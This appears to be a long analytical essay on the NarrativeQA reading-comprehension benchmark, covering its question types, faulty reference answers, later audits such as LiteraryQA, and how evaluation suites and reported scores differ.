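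The six types that involve an event add up to 74% of the 1,000 questions, which Mou and colleagues round to about 75%. When the same questions are sorted by their answers, only 28% of the answers are events, and 56.5% are people, places or things. The apparent contradiction comes from the two ways of sorting. The answer to "Where was Armitage discovered alive?" is a location, but the reader has to know about an event to give it.

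So "about events" is a weaker description than it sounds. The largest type covers who, where or what in a single event, and a reader needs to know about only one discovery to answer "Italy". The best support for the first premise comes from the 41% of questions about causes, times and nested events, which connect two events, or an event with a state or a description.

The 41% figure is also rather uncertain. When a question fitted two types, annotators had to choose the one about a relation between events if answering required understanding that relation. Two annotators labelled the same 150 questions and agreed on the type of 88% of them. Mou and colleagues also report a kappa of 89.9%. Kappa corrects agreement for chance and should never be higher than plain agreement, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

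Mou and colleagues then trained a language model to predict the type from the question alone, and it was right 70% of the time. It most often mistook nested questions for questions about a person, place or thing in an event, and vice versa. They concluded that their definition of nested questions needed to be clearer.

### Which types get low scores

The best system scored highest on relations between concepts and lowest on causes. Mou and colleagues take the scores as evidence that all three kinds of relation between events (cause, time and nesting) are hard for such systems. The scores support this for causes and nested events but not for time, where the system scored 28.0, about the same as its overall 27.9 on the validation questions. The scores for book attributes and actions come from only 29 and 18 questions, respectively.

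Differences in wording may partly explain the low score for causes. The reference answer about Barabas is "He robbed him", so a system that answered "because the governor took all his money" would share no words with it and score 0.

In the summary setting, the score drops from 66.9 overall to 55.0 on questions with event answers. The overall score includes those questions, so the gap between them and the other questions is larger. Questions with event answers make up about 39% of the test set if each question counts as two question-answer pairs, so the others must have averaged about 74.5. The system had the whole summary to read, so the difference of almost 20 points may come from comprehension or wording, but not from a failure to find the right passage.

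### A person as the answer

Almost a third of the questions in the original sample ask for a person, but these questions don't necessarily test whether a system understands a character. For example, a system can name Mortimer Treginnis' sister without being able to answer anything else about her.

The *Ghostbusters II* question is more interesting because answering it takes some inference. The summary states that Dana Barrett has had a son, Oscar, but nobody says so in the part of the script that Kočiský and colleagues picked out. A man called Frank makes faces at a nine-month-old baby in a buggy and tells Dana, "That's a good-looking kid you got there, Ms. Barrett." The reader has to work out from this remark whose baby it is. The answer is still only a family relationship, and does not cover how Dana feels about Oscar or what she would do to protect him.

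Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier tests for questions about character in their paper on *TVSHOWGUESS*, a test in which a system has to guess which character in a television script is speaking. They found that only a small portion of NarrativeQA's questions were about character, and most of those were about simple facts such as age, place of birth and profession. In their view, questions about personality, emotional state and the effect of past experience were missing.

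This is a little too harsh. Their evidence is the classification by Mou and colleagues, which has no type for character, so a question about somebody's motives counts as a question about a cause. Two of the examples in that study are clearly about character in the fuller sense:

- "Why didn't Anne accept Gilberts proposal?" The answer is "She's dreaming of true love".
- "Why does the princess agree to let Ermyntrude pretend to be her?" The answer is "Because she is timid".

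Such questions ask what a person is like, but only for one trait or wish at one moment, and the reference answer is a few words long. A reader who understood Anne could explain what had changed by the end of the novel, when she accepts Gilbert, but the question about the first proposal doesn't ask for that explanation.

Questions about feelings are easy to write when someone plans for them. For *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them*, Xu, Ritchie and colleagues (2022) had people with training in education or psychology write 10,580 questions of seven types on fairy tales, and 9.7% of the questions are about feelings. One asks how a princess felt when she grew horns, and "upset", "angry" and "horrified" are all acceptable answers. Xu and colleagues criticize NarrativeQA for giving its workers no protocol to make sure the questions covered different reading skills. The criticism is fair,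 since the mix of subjects in NarrativeQA depends largely on what the workers happened to think of.

### One event or a timeline

The question about what Almayer was doing when Nina left links two events that happen at the same time. The question about Rogers, from *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*, needs a single date. The year is in the title and is also given in one paragraph of the story, where Rogers lived from 1898 to 1927, slept, and has been awake since 2419. Neither question requires a reader to reconstruct a timeline, which would mean putting many events in order, including those that the author tells out of order, and working out how much time passed between them.

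None of the nine question types asks for a sequence of events, and NarrativeQA's answers are too short to hold one.

In *Chronological Passage Assembling in RAG framework for Temporal Question Answering*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how well systems answer NarrativeQA's questions about time. They selected the 1,111 of 10,557 test questions that contain "when", "while", "during", "after" or "before". Their own system retrieves passages together with what happens just before and after them. A model judge accepted 25.7% of its answers to all questions, but only 19.5% of its answers to the selected ones. The six other systems they tested also did worse on the selected questions.

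Kim and colleagues describe these questions as requiring reasoning over several related events. Some of them surely do, but selecting questions by the five words also includes ones like "Where do Anne and Philippa stay after their first year in college?" The answer is "Patty's place", and the first year in college only identifies which stay is meant. Kim and colleagues made the same selection from GutenQA, another set of questions about books, and their system did slightly better on the questions with time words, 27.5% against 24.8%. So the words do not make a question hard. The selected NarrativeQA questions may be harder because they mention two events, or for some reason unrelated to time.

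Tests that do ask about order suggest that it is still a weakness. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked four models how pairs of events in narrative passages were related in time. All four were less accurate when the passage told the later event first:

| Model | Told in order | Told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 21.4% |
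| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen | 25.7% | 17.5% |

The order in which the researchers listed the two events also mattered. The drop came from cases where both the passage and the list put the later event first, and it was statistically significant for three of the four models. Flashbacks are common in novels and films, so a model could do well on NarrativeQA's time questions and still lose track of the order of a story. On *NovelQA* (2024), a later set of questions about novels, models also scored lower on "times" and "span" questions. *NovelQA* attributes this to difficulty in keeping track of time and space over long texts.

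### One cause or a chain of causes

The questions about causes are among the best in NarrativeQA. To explain why Barabas is angry, a reader has to connect his anger with something the governor did, possibly in a different scene. But the answer "He robbed him" includes only one cause, and a person could give it without understanding how the robbery came about.

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, set a higher standard. They argue that a reader of a story should be able to say where everything is, in what order things happen, how one event leads to another, and how people's beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to their actions. They treat a question about a cause as a comparison between what happened and what could have happened instead, and a good answer as a chain of reasons. In their example, a dog called Rover runs out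 into the rain and comes straight back in. The full answer to why Rover came in instead of staying outside is that it was raining, that rain wets things outside but not things inside, and that most dogs prefer to be dry.

Dunietz and colleagues' main objection to letting people write whatever questions they like is that writers pick what seems interesting and leave out what seems obvious, even if the obvious part is essential to understanding the story. For example, a question writer who has just read that the governor robbed Barabas will not ask whether Barabas still had the money afterwards. The researchers mention NarrativeQA as a dataset that makes questions harder by reducing the words shared between question and text, and argue that harder questions do not guarantee better coverage.

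NarrativeQA could have included more questions about causes, although a full chain of causes for every event would be very expensive to write for so many books and scripts, and ROUGE-L could not score it sensibly. Questions about causes make up 27.8% of the fairy-tale questions by Xu and colleagues, more than twice the share that Mou and colleagues found in NarrativeQA.

### "Social injustice"

Questions about what a work means are very rare. In the sample, 2.9% of the questions are about attributes of the book, mostly its protagonist or main location, as in the London example. Only 0.6% of the answers are themselves attributes of the book, such as its theme.

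One question is "Name the major theme used in the Adventures of Sherlock Holmes?", and the reference answer is "Social injustice". The book is a collection of twelve stories, and good readers could use evidence from several of them to argue for social injustice, the power of reason, or justice outside the law.

Scoring against the reference answer treats this as a matter of fact. "Justice outside the law" gets a ROUGE-L of 0, because "justice" and "injustice" are different words, while "social class" gets 0.50 for the word "social". A model judge would avoid some of these absurd results, but if it is told to compare answers with the reference, it still has to mark a different, well-supported theme as wrong.

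The worker who wrote "Social injustice" had only the summary, so the phrase either repeats the summary writer's opinion or gives the worker's own impression from several hundred words about the book. A system that gives the same answer has named a theme that someone else had already chosen. A test of interpretation would have to ask for reasons and, in its scoring, accept more than one conclusion.

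In *NarraBench*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) list fifty tasks involved in understanding a narrative and mark whether each has one correct answer, a most common answer, or a range of answers that depend on the reader. "Who is telling?" has one correct answer, while "What is the moral of the story?" has a range. All but two of the 39 tests whose data they could obtain assumed a single correct answer, so NarrativeQA is typical in this respect.

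### What a plot summary leaves out

The first premise holds in a limited form, since the questions are about the plot but cover only as much of it as fits into a summary. For *Attention Flows* (2026), Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues collected Wikipedia plot summaries of 150 novels and matched each sentence to the chapters it describes. The average summary has 38.5 sentences and the average novel has 32 chapters, which leaves little more than one sentence per chapter. Hicke and colleagues treat such a summary as a record of what its writers found important. A minor scene, or a character who appears in two chapters and changes nothing, will therefore rarely get into a summary, and a NarrativeQA worker could not ask about one that was left out.

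Summaries also leave out things that are not plot. In *TVSHOWGUESS*, Sang and colleagues describe a synopsis as a plain account of the main characters, time, place, important plot points and resolution. Its writer has already worked out from the scenes what the characters were doing. The synopsis loses the author's style and most of what the characters imply. *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments* (2022), by some of the same researchers, lists NarrativeQA as covering events, characters and setting, but not the role each part plays in a story, such as a turning point. It names flashbacks, the narrator's viewpoint and symbolism as needing closer study.

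NarrativeQA lacks questions like two of the samples in *NarraBench*, "From whose POV are we seeing events?" and "Is this using figurative language?" Both are ordinary questions in a literature class, but a person who has read only a plot summary would have trouble writing either about a particular scene. Hamilton and colleagues found no usable test of style, so other tests share this gap.

The full-story setting partly makes up for this. Even a plain question can require a reader to understand what people leave unsaid, because the reader has to find the answer in the script rather than the summary. Frank's remark about the good-looking kid is an example. Kočiský and colleagues point out that dialogue rarely describes things directly, so a system has to "read between the lines" to answer questions written from a description.

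NarrativeQA's questions are poorly suited to testing whether a system notices suspense or surprise, which depend on when the reader learns something. The question about the bayonet wound in *Jacob's Ladder* asks for "the fatal injury" that leads to Jacob's death. Anyone who reads the question knows the ending before opening the script, so the answer cannot show whether a system noticed the surprise.

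## Mismatched texts and faulty reference answers

The third premise also requires the reference answers to be right, because even a perfect grader would make mistakes if it compared responses with wrong answers. The workers who checked the questions for Kočiský and colleagues rejected very few, but they saw only the summaries, so they could not tell when a summary belonged to another story or had a detail wrong. Researchers who later re-examined the data found many more faults.

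### Four kinds of fault

Some stories in NarrativeQA have the wrong summary. One question about the film *Point Break* asks how a character called Grommet dies, and both reference answers describe a fall, which is how he dies in the 2015 remake. The script in NarrativeQA is for the 1991 original, in which he dies of a gunshot wound during a bank robbery. Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues found in *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024) that the workers had received the Wikipedia summary of the remake. Scoring against these answers therefore favours a system that remembers the remake over one that reads the script carefully.

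Other questions have no proper answer even with the right summary. The question about the Liverpool crew in Joseph Conrad's *Youth* originally read "Why is a new ship brought in from Liverpool?" No new ship comes from Liverpool, and both reference answers explain why a new crew is brought in. Another question is "How old is Anne's youngest daughter?" Its reference answers, "14 but almost 15" and "15", give Rilla's age at the beginning of *Rilla of Ingleside*. The novel covers more than four years, and Rilla is 19 by the end, so "19" is also right.

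A reference answer can also be wrong when the question is fine. In *Zuleika Dobson*, nearly all of Oxford's undergraduates die for love of Zuleika, who then orders a special train. For a question about how Zuleika chooses to leave Oxford, the first reference is "On a train" and the second is "All of the undergraduate students." NarrativeQA also has a question about how many people die for Zuleika, so the second worker may have entered that answer in the wrong place. A single bad reference does limited harm, because "on a train" still earns full marks against the other.

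The story files also contain text that is not part of the story. *NanoLongEmbed / NanoNarrativeQA*, Hakari-Bench's description of a search test that uses the 355 test stories, mentions Project Gutenberg headers, licence text, HTML code and standard text from script websites. This extra text takes up space in a context window, and a retriever may pick a paragraph of the licence instead of a useful passage, but it does not make any reference answer wrong.

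The one file that Cho found to be almost 99% off its expected size may have the opposite problem, since either that version or DeepMind's probably contains very little of the story. Only about thirty questions depend on it. Comparing file sizes would not have caught the *Point Break* error, because the script is complete but paired with the wrong summary.

### The LiteraryQA audit

Bonomo and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the data when they made LiteraryQA. They ran their cleaning procedure on all three parts of NarrativeQA but checked only the test part by hand. The table shows how they cut the 10,557 test questions to 3,785.

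| Step | Stories | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original test part | 355 | 10,557 |
| Film scripts | −178 | −5,207 |
| Plays | −20 | −573 |
| Works that are not narratives | −11 | −234 |
| Books with the wrong summary | −8 | −320 |
| Left after selecting books | 138 | 4,223 |
| Duplicate questions | | −125 |
| Question and answer both rewritten | | −308 |
| New duplicates created by rewriting | | −5 |
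| LiteraryQA | 138 | 3,785 |

Bonomo and colleagues first went through all 177 test books and found that eight had the wrong summary, even though annotators had checked every pair in 2017. These eight books account for 320 of the 5,350 questions about books, or 6%. Bonomo and colleagues also removed the plays and the works that are not narratives, because they wanted texts of a similar form and style. The questions about a play may be fine, so only 8 of the 39 removed books count against the quality of NarrativeQA's data.

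For the other 138 books, they wrote a program to extract the story from Project Gutenberg's web pages. It removes HTML code and then looks for phrases that mark where a book starts or ends. A line such as "THE END." usually counts as the end only if it comes in the last tenth of the text. They designed it to keep the whole story, even if some unrelated text stayed in.

On average, the program removed 3,248 tokens per book, or 12% of the text. This percentage is high because some books are very short. Beatrix Potter is one of the most common authors in LiteraryQA, and a licence of a few thousand tokens can be longer than one of her tales.

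The last step was to correct the questions and answers. A rule based on ROUGE-L found 125 near-duplicates, which Bonomo and colleagues checked and removed. They then had Claude 3.5 Haiku check each question against the summary and rewrite, with as few changes as possible, any that had a spelling or grammar mistake, made a false assumption, or had no clear answer in the summary. Haiku then did the same for each reference answer, which had to be correct and complete according to the summary and add nothing to it.

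Haiku changed the question or its answer in 1,608 of the 4,223 cases (38%). Many of these changes were only paraphrases, so the figure doesn't measure the share of NarrativeQA that is wrong. For example, when the question was who Philip Carey was sent to live with after his mother's death, Haiku replaced the correct reference answer, "Aunt and uncle", with the more detailed "Philip was sent to live with his aunt Louisa and uncle William Carey".

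### How people checked the corrections

Two of the researchers each spent about 30 hours on a sample of 583 questions from 20 books. They first judged the original questions and answers by the criteria Haiku had used. The table below gives the share that each seems to have found acceptable, and their agreement, measured by kappa.

| | First researcher | Second researcher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
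| Questions | 80% | 85% | 0.75 |
| First reference answers | 87% | 85% | 0.71 |
| Second reference answers | 82% | 75% | 0.68 |

The meaning of the percentages is somewhat unclear. Bonomo and colleagues label them as shares of "accepted modifications" but also say that the judgments came before any modification. If the percentages refer to the original data, the researchers found fault with 15–20% of the questions and 13–25% of the reference answers. These ranges are a better estimate of the error rate than 38%, although they still include spelling and grammar mistakes that would hardly affect a score.

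Bonomo and colleagues also give two figures for the average agreement, 0.83 in their text and 0.71 in their table. The lower one is the correct average of the three kappas. The higher one may be a slip, since the first researcher's percentages average 82.93%. A kappa of 0.71 is still fairly good. With the acceptance rates above, it means that the two researchers disagreed on about 7% of the questions and 11% of the second reference answers. These disagreements are numerous compared with the faults they found, so what counts as a fault is partly a matter of opinion.

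The two researchers then judged Haiku's changes, which affected 176 of the 583 questions. They accepted 95% or 96% of the results when Haiku had changed only the question or only the answers, but only 65% when it had changed both, because errors in the new question and the new answer tended to compound each other. Bonomo and colleagues therefore removed from LiteraryQA all 308 questions where Haiku had changed both.

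These checks show that Haiku's remaining changes are mostly sound, but not that it found every fault. Bonomo and colleagues chose to prioritize the quality of the corrections over catching every error. Haiku and the two researchers also worked from the summaries, as the original workers had. They could see that no ship came from Liverpool, but they would have missed any errors in the summaries themselves.

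### Checks against the full text

Finding errors in a summary requires checking it against the story. For *L-Eval*, a collection of long-text tests, An, Gong and colleagues (2023) used 20 of NarrativeQA's books with 182 questions. They gave the books to Claude-100k, an early Anthropic model with a context window of 100,000 tokens, and asked it to answer each question and explain its answer. If the answer was very different from the reference, or if Claude found no answer in the text, they corrected or removed the question. Some questions named a main character who did not appear in the book, which suggests another wrong pairing.

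An and colleagues do not report how many NarrativeQA questions they changed or removed, so their work gives no error rate. The longest book they used has 210,541 tokens, about twice as many as Claude-100k could take in, so Claude could have missed an answer because it had not received that part of the text. People made the final decision about each question, which makes this less of a problem.

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind included film scripts. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a million-token context window, answer 500 random test questions, each from the whole book or script. Model judges that compared the answers with the references accepted close to 65% of the answers. Another judge, given the full story instead of the references, accepted more.

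To find out why, Bohnet and colleagues examined ten random answers that the full-story judge had accepted and the others had rejected. They concluded that the references were wholly or partly wrong in nine cases. This is weak evidence of how common such errors are, because the sample included only disputed answers.

The count of nine is also generous, because it includes a question for which Bohnet and colleagues call both answers correct. The question asks who tries to make Sonny, the bank robber in *Dog Day Afternoon*, surrender. The references name his mother, and Gemini named a detective. In the tenth case, the reference was right and Gemini was wrong. Peter Pan mistakes a pram for an animal, but Gemini answered that he thought it was something to sit in. The full-story judge accepted this answer, but the judge was also Gemini 1.5 Pro and may have been too lenient with its own answers.

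The clearest errors are in the scripts, which account for five of the ten cases. In addition to *Point Break*, there are two films whose script differs from the summary:

- In *Phone Booth*, a sniper demonstrates the threat to a man in a phone booth. The references have the sniper shooting a toy robot, as in the summary. In the script, the bullet hits the phone book.
- In *Miami Vice*, the references place a gunfight at the port of Miami. Gemini put it on the Indian River, which Bohnet and colleagues confirmed from the script.

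A script posted online may be an early draft, and films often change during production. Wikipedia describes the finished film, so a summary can be of the right film and still contradict the script. The annotators in 2017 checked whether the story and summary were for the same work, which would not have revealed such differences. Novels should have this problem much less often, because the summary writer usually read the same text that is on Project Gutenberg.

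LiteraryQA therefore leaves out the stories that may need checking most. The 178 test scripts have 5,207 questions, or 49% of the test set, and no audit of similar scale seems to cover them. DeepMind has apparently not corrected the original data either, so anyone who downloads NarrativeQA from its repository still gets the faulty questions. Ecosyste.ms's October 2025 record of the repository dates the last change to April 2020.

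### How much the faults lower scores

Bonomo and colleagues scored two models on the original 177 books, on the 138 books they kept, and on LiteraryQA. In the table below, differences between the first two columns come from removing books, and differences between the last two come from the cleaning.

| | 177 books, original questions | 138 books, original questions | 138 books, LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
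| Claude 3.5 Haiku, ROUGE-L | 0.208 | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, F1 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.282 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, METEOR | 0.274 | 0.286 | 0.299 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, exact match | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.230 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, F1 | 0.252 | 0.261 | 0.258 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, METEOR | 0.264 | 0.275 | 0.283 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, exact match | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.016 |

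Removing the 39 books raised ROUGE-L by about 0.01 for both models, so wrong summaries can explain only a small part of their low scores. Even if Haiku had scored zero on all 320 mismatched questions, removing them would have raised its ROUGE-L only from 0.208 to 0.221.

The cleaning raised Haiku's ROUGE-L but left Gemini's almost unchanged. Both models should have gained if the cleaning had mainly replaced wrong answers with right ones. Gemini's F1 and exact match went down, although Bonomo and colleagues write that the tested models score higher on every metric.

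The exact matches are the best evidence that Haiku gained from having written the new references. The number of Haiku's answers that matched a reference word for word rose from about 52 on the original questions to about 161 on LiteraryQA, even though LiteraryQA has fewer questions. Gemini's matches fell from about 107 to about 60.

The length of the new answers may also have played a part. Haiku's rewritten answers average 6.9 tokens, compared with 4.2 for NarrativeQA's answers overall. Longer references favour a model that writes longer answers, even if those answers are no more accurate. Comparing more models before and after the cleaning would help separate these effects, as would using a different model to make the corrections.

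METEOR, which depends less on exact wording, rose by 0.013 for Haiku and 0.008 for Gemini. These gains are probably closer to the real benefit of the cleaning. They suggest that faulty questions and answers are not the main reason these two models get low word-overlap scores on the books.

The faults would lower a better system's score more. A model with a ROUGE-L of 0.22 loses little on a question with a wrong reference, because it would probably have scored low on that question anyway. A system that answered every question correctly from the text would still fail nearly all of the 320 mismatched questions, even if a model judge recognized every answer that agreed with a reference, so it could not score much above 94% on the test books. Other wrong references would lower that limit further, and the limit for the scripts is unknown.

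## Which version of the test a reported score comes from

Faulty references lower most systems' scores by only a few points, but switching from summaries to full stories can lower them by thirty. In their original experiments, Kočiský and colleagues tested the same type of neural network in both settings, a span-prediction model that copies a continuous stretch of the text as its answer. On the test questions, it had a ROUGE-L of 36.3 with the summaries and 6.2 with the full stories.

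An untrained program that copied the eight words most similar to the question scored slightly higher than 6.2. Kočiský and colleagues suspected that the model failed because the stories share so little wording and grammar with the summaries used to write the questions. Their training method may have made this worse. In the full-story setting, the model received only retrieved passages, which they found by searching with the right answer during training but with the question during testing. The model was therefore trained on passages that resembled the answer and tested on passages that often did not.

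The gap varies between systems. A second network, which built its answers one word at a time from words in the text, fell from 22.3 on the summaries to 14.0 on the full stories. The program that was given the right answer and copied the most similar stretch of text fell from 59.9 to 49.9. It searched the whole story, so the ten-point drop came from the stories being worded differently from the summaries.

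A score of 36 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the system read the summaries or the full stories. It was the best result for a neural network on the summaries, and would have been more than twice the best on the full stories. BART's later score of 66.9 also comes from the summaries.

### What the evaluation suites do with the data

Many scores for language models come from evaluation suites, which combine existing tests so that developers can run them together. Each suite uses a particular setting and usually a sample of the questions, and some change the metric, but all of them keep the name NarrativeQA.

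*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, uses only the summaries. Asking every question would have cost too much, so HELM picks one at random for each document, which would make 355 questions for the test set, and scores the answers by F1. It describes the questions as "non-localized", meaning that the answer is not in one place. That description fits a screenplay better than a summary, where everything is within about 650 tokens.

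*SCROLLS* (2022) uses the full stories, which average 51,653 words, with licences and HTML code removed. It keeps the test answers private, so developers must submit their systems' answers for scoring by F1. Everyone therefore has the same texts and the same scoring program. *SCROLLS* lists 71,187 NarrativeQA examples for the 46,765 questions because it splits training and validation questions with several reference answers into separate examples.

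Even when systems are tested on the same texts, they differ in how much of each text they can process. CoLT5, the best system on SCROLLS in May 2023, could process 16,384 tokens, about a quarter of an average story.

*ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) tested language models without special training on 500 selected questions, again with full stories and F1. If a story was too long for a model, the researchers cut off the end and added a note that they had done so. Claude v1.3 had the highest score, 32.6, with a window of 8,000 tokens, enough for about 6,000 words, or an eighth of the average story. GPT-4 scored 27.6 with a window of about the same size.

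Claude's lead over GPT-4 may come more from answer format than from reading comprehension. Shaham and colleagues asked Claude to put its final answer between tags, as Anthropic recommended, but did not ask GPT-4 to. They also found that GPT-4 often gave a correct answer in a full sentence when the instructions asked for a phrase, and the extra words lower the F1 score.

*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) includes a NarrativeQA task with 200 test questions, also scored by F1. Its stories average only 18,409 words. Bai and colleagues say they sampled at random, but the stories for 200 random questions should average about 50,000 words, so they must also have selected shorter stories or shortened long ones. Even these texts average about 24,500 tokens, too many for the context window of the best model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, which scored 23.6. Llama 2, with a window of only 4,000 tokens,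 scored 18.7.

LongBench's 200 questions are still in use. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) lists them with the same average length and combines the NarrativeQA result with results from other tasks into a single LongBench score. That score alone does not show how well a model did on NarrativeQA.

An and colleagues corrected some of the questions for the books in L-Eval, which average 62,335 tokens. Any text beyond a model's limit is cut from the end. Claude-100k scored only 10.4 on F1 because its answers were on average 127 words longer than the references. When An and colleagues told the same model how many words to write, its score on the same books rose to 19.1.

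Hudson and Al Moubayed (2022) wanted their suite, *MuLD*, to contain only long documents, so they dropped every story under 10,000 tokens. This removed 296 of the 10,557 test questions. They report an average length of 88,579 tokens, compared with 57,780 in the original test set. Dropping so few questions cannot explain the difference, so they probably counted tokens differently.

A retriever gave the tested networks only ten passages of 200 tokens each, together about 2% of an average story. The better network, Longformer, reached a ROUGE-L of 22.1. That score reflects both search and reading, although the suite was meant to test how systems handle long documents.

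Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, replaced word overlap with a model judge. They used 100 questions and shortened each story to one of five lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, by cutting text from the end. The median story has about 73,000 tokens, so most stories fit at the longest setting. GPT-4o compares each answer with the references and gives it 0 to 3 points, with 0 for any answer that is incoherent or repetitive. The final score runs from 0 to 100, but it is not the percentage of right answers, because a partly correct answer earns 33.

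The table lists the suites that use the stories, with a leading score for each.

| Suite | Text the model gets | Test questions | Metric | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCROLLS (2022) | Story, up to the model's limit | Test part, private answers | F1 | 31.0 (CoLT5, 2023, on the ZeroSCROLLS questions) |
| MuLD (2022) | Ten retrieved passages | 10,261 | ROUGE-L | 22.1 (Longformer) |
| ZeroSCROLLS (2023) | Story, up to the model's limit | 500 | F1 | 32.6 (Claude v1.3) |
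| L-Eval (2023) | Book, up to the model's limit | 182 | F1 | 19.1 (Claude-100k, told the answer length) |
| LongBench (2023) | Story, 18,409 words on average | 200 | F1 | 23.6 (GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k) |
| HELMET (2024) | Story, cut to a set length | 100 | GPT-4o judge | 55.3 (GPT-4o) |

The scores do not show progress from 22 to 55 in two years, because no two rows describe the same test.

Bonomo and colleagues also say that ∞Bench, a suite with texts of about 200,000 tokens, includes NarrativeQA. This appears to be a mistake. Yen and colleagues took questions about novels from ∞Bench and list them separately from NarrativeQA. According to Mai and Attia, in *HELM Long Context*, ∞Bench uses novels from websites, with the main characters' names replaced so that models would rely less on having seen the books before. Some of the novels may also be in NarrativeQA, but a score on ∞Bench is not a NarrativeQA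 score.

### Later choices

Researchers still use very different versions in 2026. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, from September, uses the summaries. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, from March, uses full texts, but only those of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, at most about a third of the average length. It randomly samples 40 of these stories with their questions and scores the answers by ROUGE-L.

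Those 40 stories come from the training and validation parts. The choice is reasonable because the study is about storing documents in a model's memory, and shorter texts require less computation. But its scores cannot be compared with results on the test part, even those from other studies that use full stories and ROUGE-L.

Mai and Attia left NarrativeQA out of the leaderboard for long texts that they introduced under Stanford's HELM name in September 2025. They looked for recent, relevant tests with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and preferred tests on which current models could still improve. NarrativeQA is older and most of its stories are shorter, so it does not fit these criteria well.

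They chose five tasks. Two use novels from ∞Bench. In one the model answers multiple-choice questions, and in the other it summarizes the plot. In the third task, the model has to find one of several similar replies in a long artificial conversation. The other two take questions from existing tests with short passages, and surround the right passages with irrelevant ones until the text is long enough. One of these uses SQuAD, whose single-sentence questions NarrativeQA's makers wanted to avoid.

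### Full-story scores for language models

The next table lists some of the more recent results with full stories. Yen and colleagues scored the same answers both by word overlap and with their judge, so their models have two scores. The other figures come from Bohnet and colleagues and from Bonomo and colleagues. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Text | Sample | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
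| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Story, cut to a set length | 100 questions | F1 / GPT-4o judge | 46.5 / 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Same | Same | Same | 38.3 / 54.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same | Same | Same | 42.8 / 50.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same | Same | Same | 16.2 / 43.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole story | 500 questions | Answers accepted by model judges | about 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Book, up to the model's limit | 177 test books | F1 | 25.2 |
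| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Same | Same | F1 | 23.8 |

These models are from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much stronger, so the table does not show how well AI can now answer the questions.

The table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores as 42.8, 50.9 and about 65. The first two are for the same answers under different metrics. The third comes from Bohnet and colleagues, who used different questions, uncut stories and judges that gave no partial credit. Any of these differences could have raised the score, and the published figures don't show how much each one contributed.

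Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower F1 than Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model (16.2 against 23.8), but a higher score from the judge (43.3 against 36.7). Yen and colleagues explain that Claude tends to add conversational text around its answers.

The table with Claude's score of 43.3 doesn't list the length of the input. In their main results, Yen and colleagues report that Claude averaged 12.6 at both 64,000 and 128,000 tokens on three tests with long documents, including NarrativeQA. If Claude had scored 43.3 on NarrativeQA at either length, its average would have been at least 14.4, even with zeros on the other two tests. So the 43.3 must come from a shorter text or a separate run.

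### What a report has to state

Two NarrativeQA scores are comparable only if the conditions behind them match, which readers can check only if the reports describe them:

- **The text.** A report should say whether the system got the summary, the whole story or a part of it. For a part, it should also give the length in tokens and explain how the researchers chose it. The length matters a great deal. On the three tests with long documents in HELMET, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 35.5 with 8,000 tokens and 59.6 with 128,000.
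- **The questions.** Readers need to know which part of the dataset the questions come from, how many there are, and how many stories they cover. Thirty questions about one book are less informative than thirty about different books, because a system that misreads the book may get many of them wrong. Corrections and removed questions also need a mention.
- **The scoring.** The metric needs its exact name. Yen and colleagues label their word-overlap scores "F1" in one place and "ROUGE-L F1" in another, which are different metrics. For a model judge, the report should name the model and give its grading scale, and say whether it saw the references, the summary or the story.
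- **The instructions.** Besides stating the answer length, researchers can show a model examples of good answers. When Yen and colleagues added two examples to the instructions for ∞Bench's questions about novels, one version of GPT-4o went from 29.8 to 48.6.
- **The training.** A report should say whether the system learned from NarrativeQA's own training questions, as BART did, or received only instructions, like the language models in ZeroSCROLLS.

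Even when all of this matches, small differences can be due to chance. A score near 50 has a margin of error of about ten points either way with 100 questions, and more than four with 500. GPT-4o's lead of 1.3 points over Llama 3.1 70B on the judge's scale is therefore too small to show which model is better.

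## Whether the questions need the whole story or a few passages

A report can state all of these conditions without showing how much of the story a system needed. The second premise of the argument for NarrativeQA is that answering a question requires information from several parts of the text. In the three films that Kočiský and colleagues examined, most questions required one long segment and only some required several. Because a long segment is still one part of the text, this evidence supports the premise for only some of the questions.

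### Finding, combining and judging the whole

A question about a long story can make three different demands on a reader, and a score does not separate them.

A question may need only a short passage that is hard to find. The buggy scene in *Ghostbusters II* shows that Oscar is Dana's child, but the lines Kočiský and colleagues quote from it do not contain the word "son", and Dana's name must appear in many other scenes.

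The reader may have to combine passages because no single one is enough. For example, to tell whether a city's mayor took office before or after a certain hurricane, the reader needs both dates, which may be far apart in the text.

Some questions require the reader to judge the story as a whole. The answer to "Where did the majority of the story occur?" is "London", but no single passage can establish this, since a scene set in London doesn't show where most of the others take place. About 3% of the questions in NarrativeQA are of this kind.

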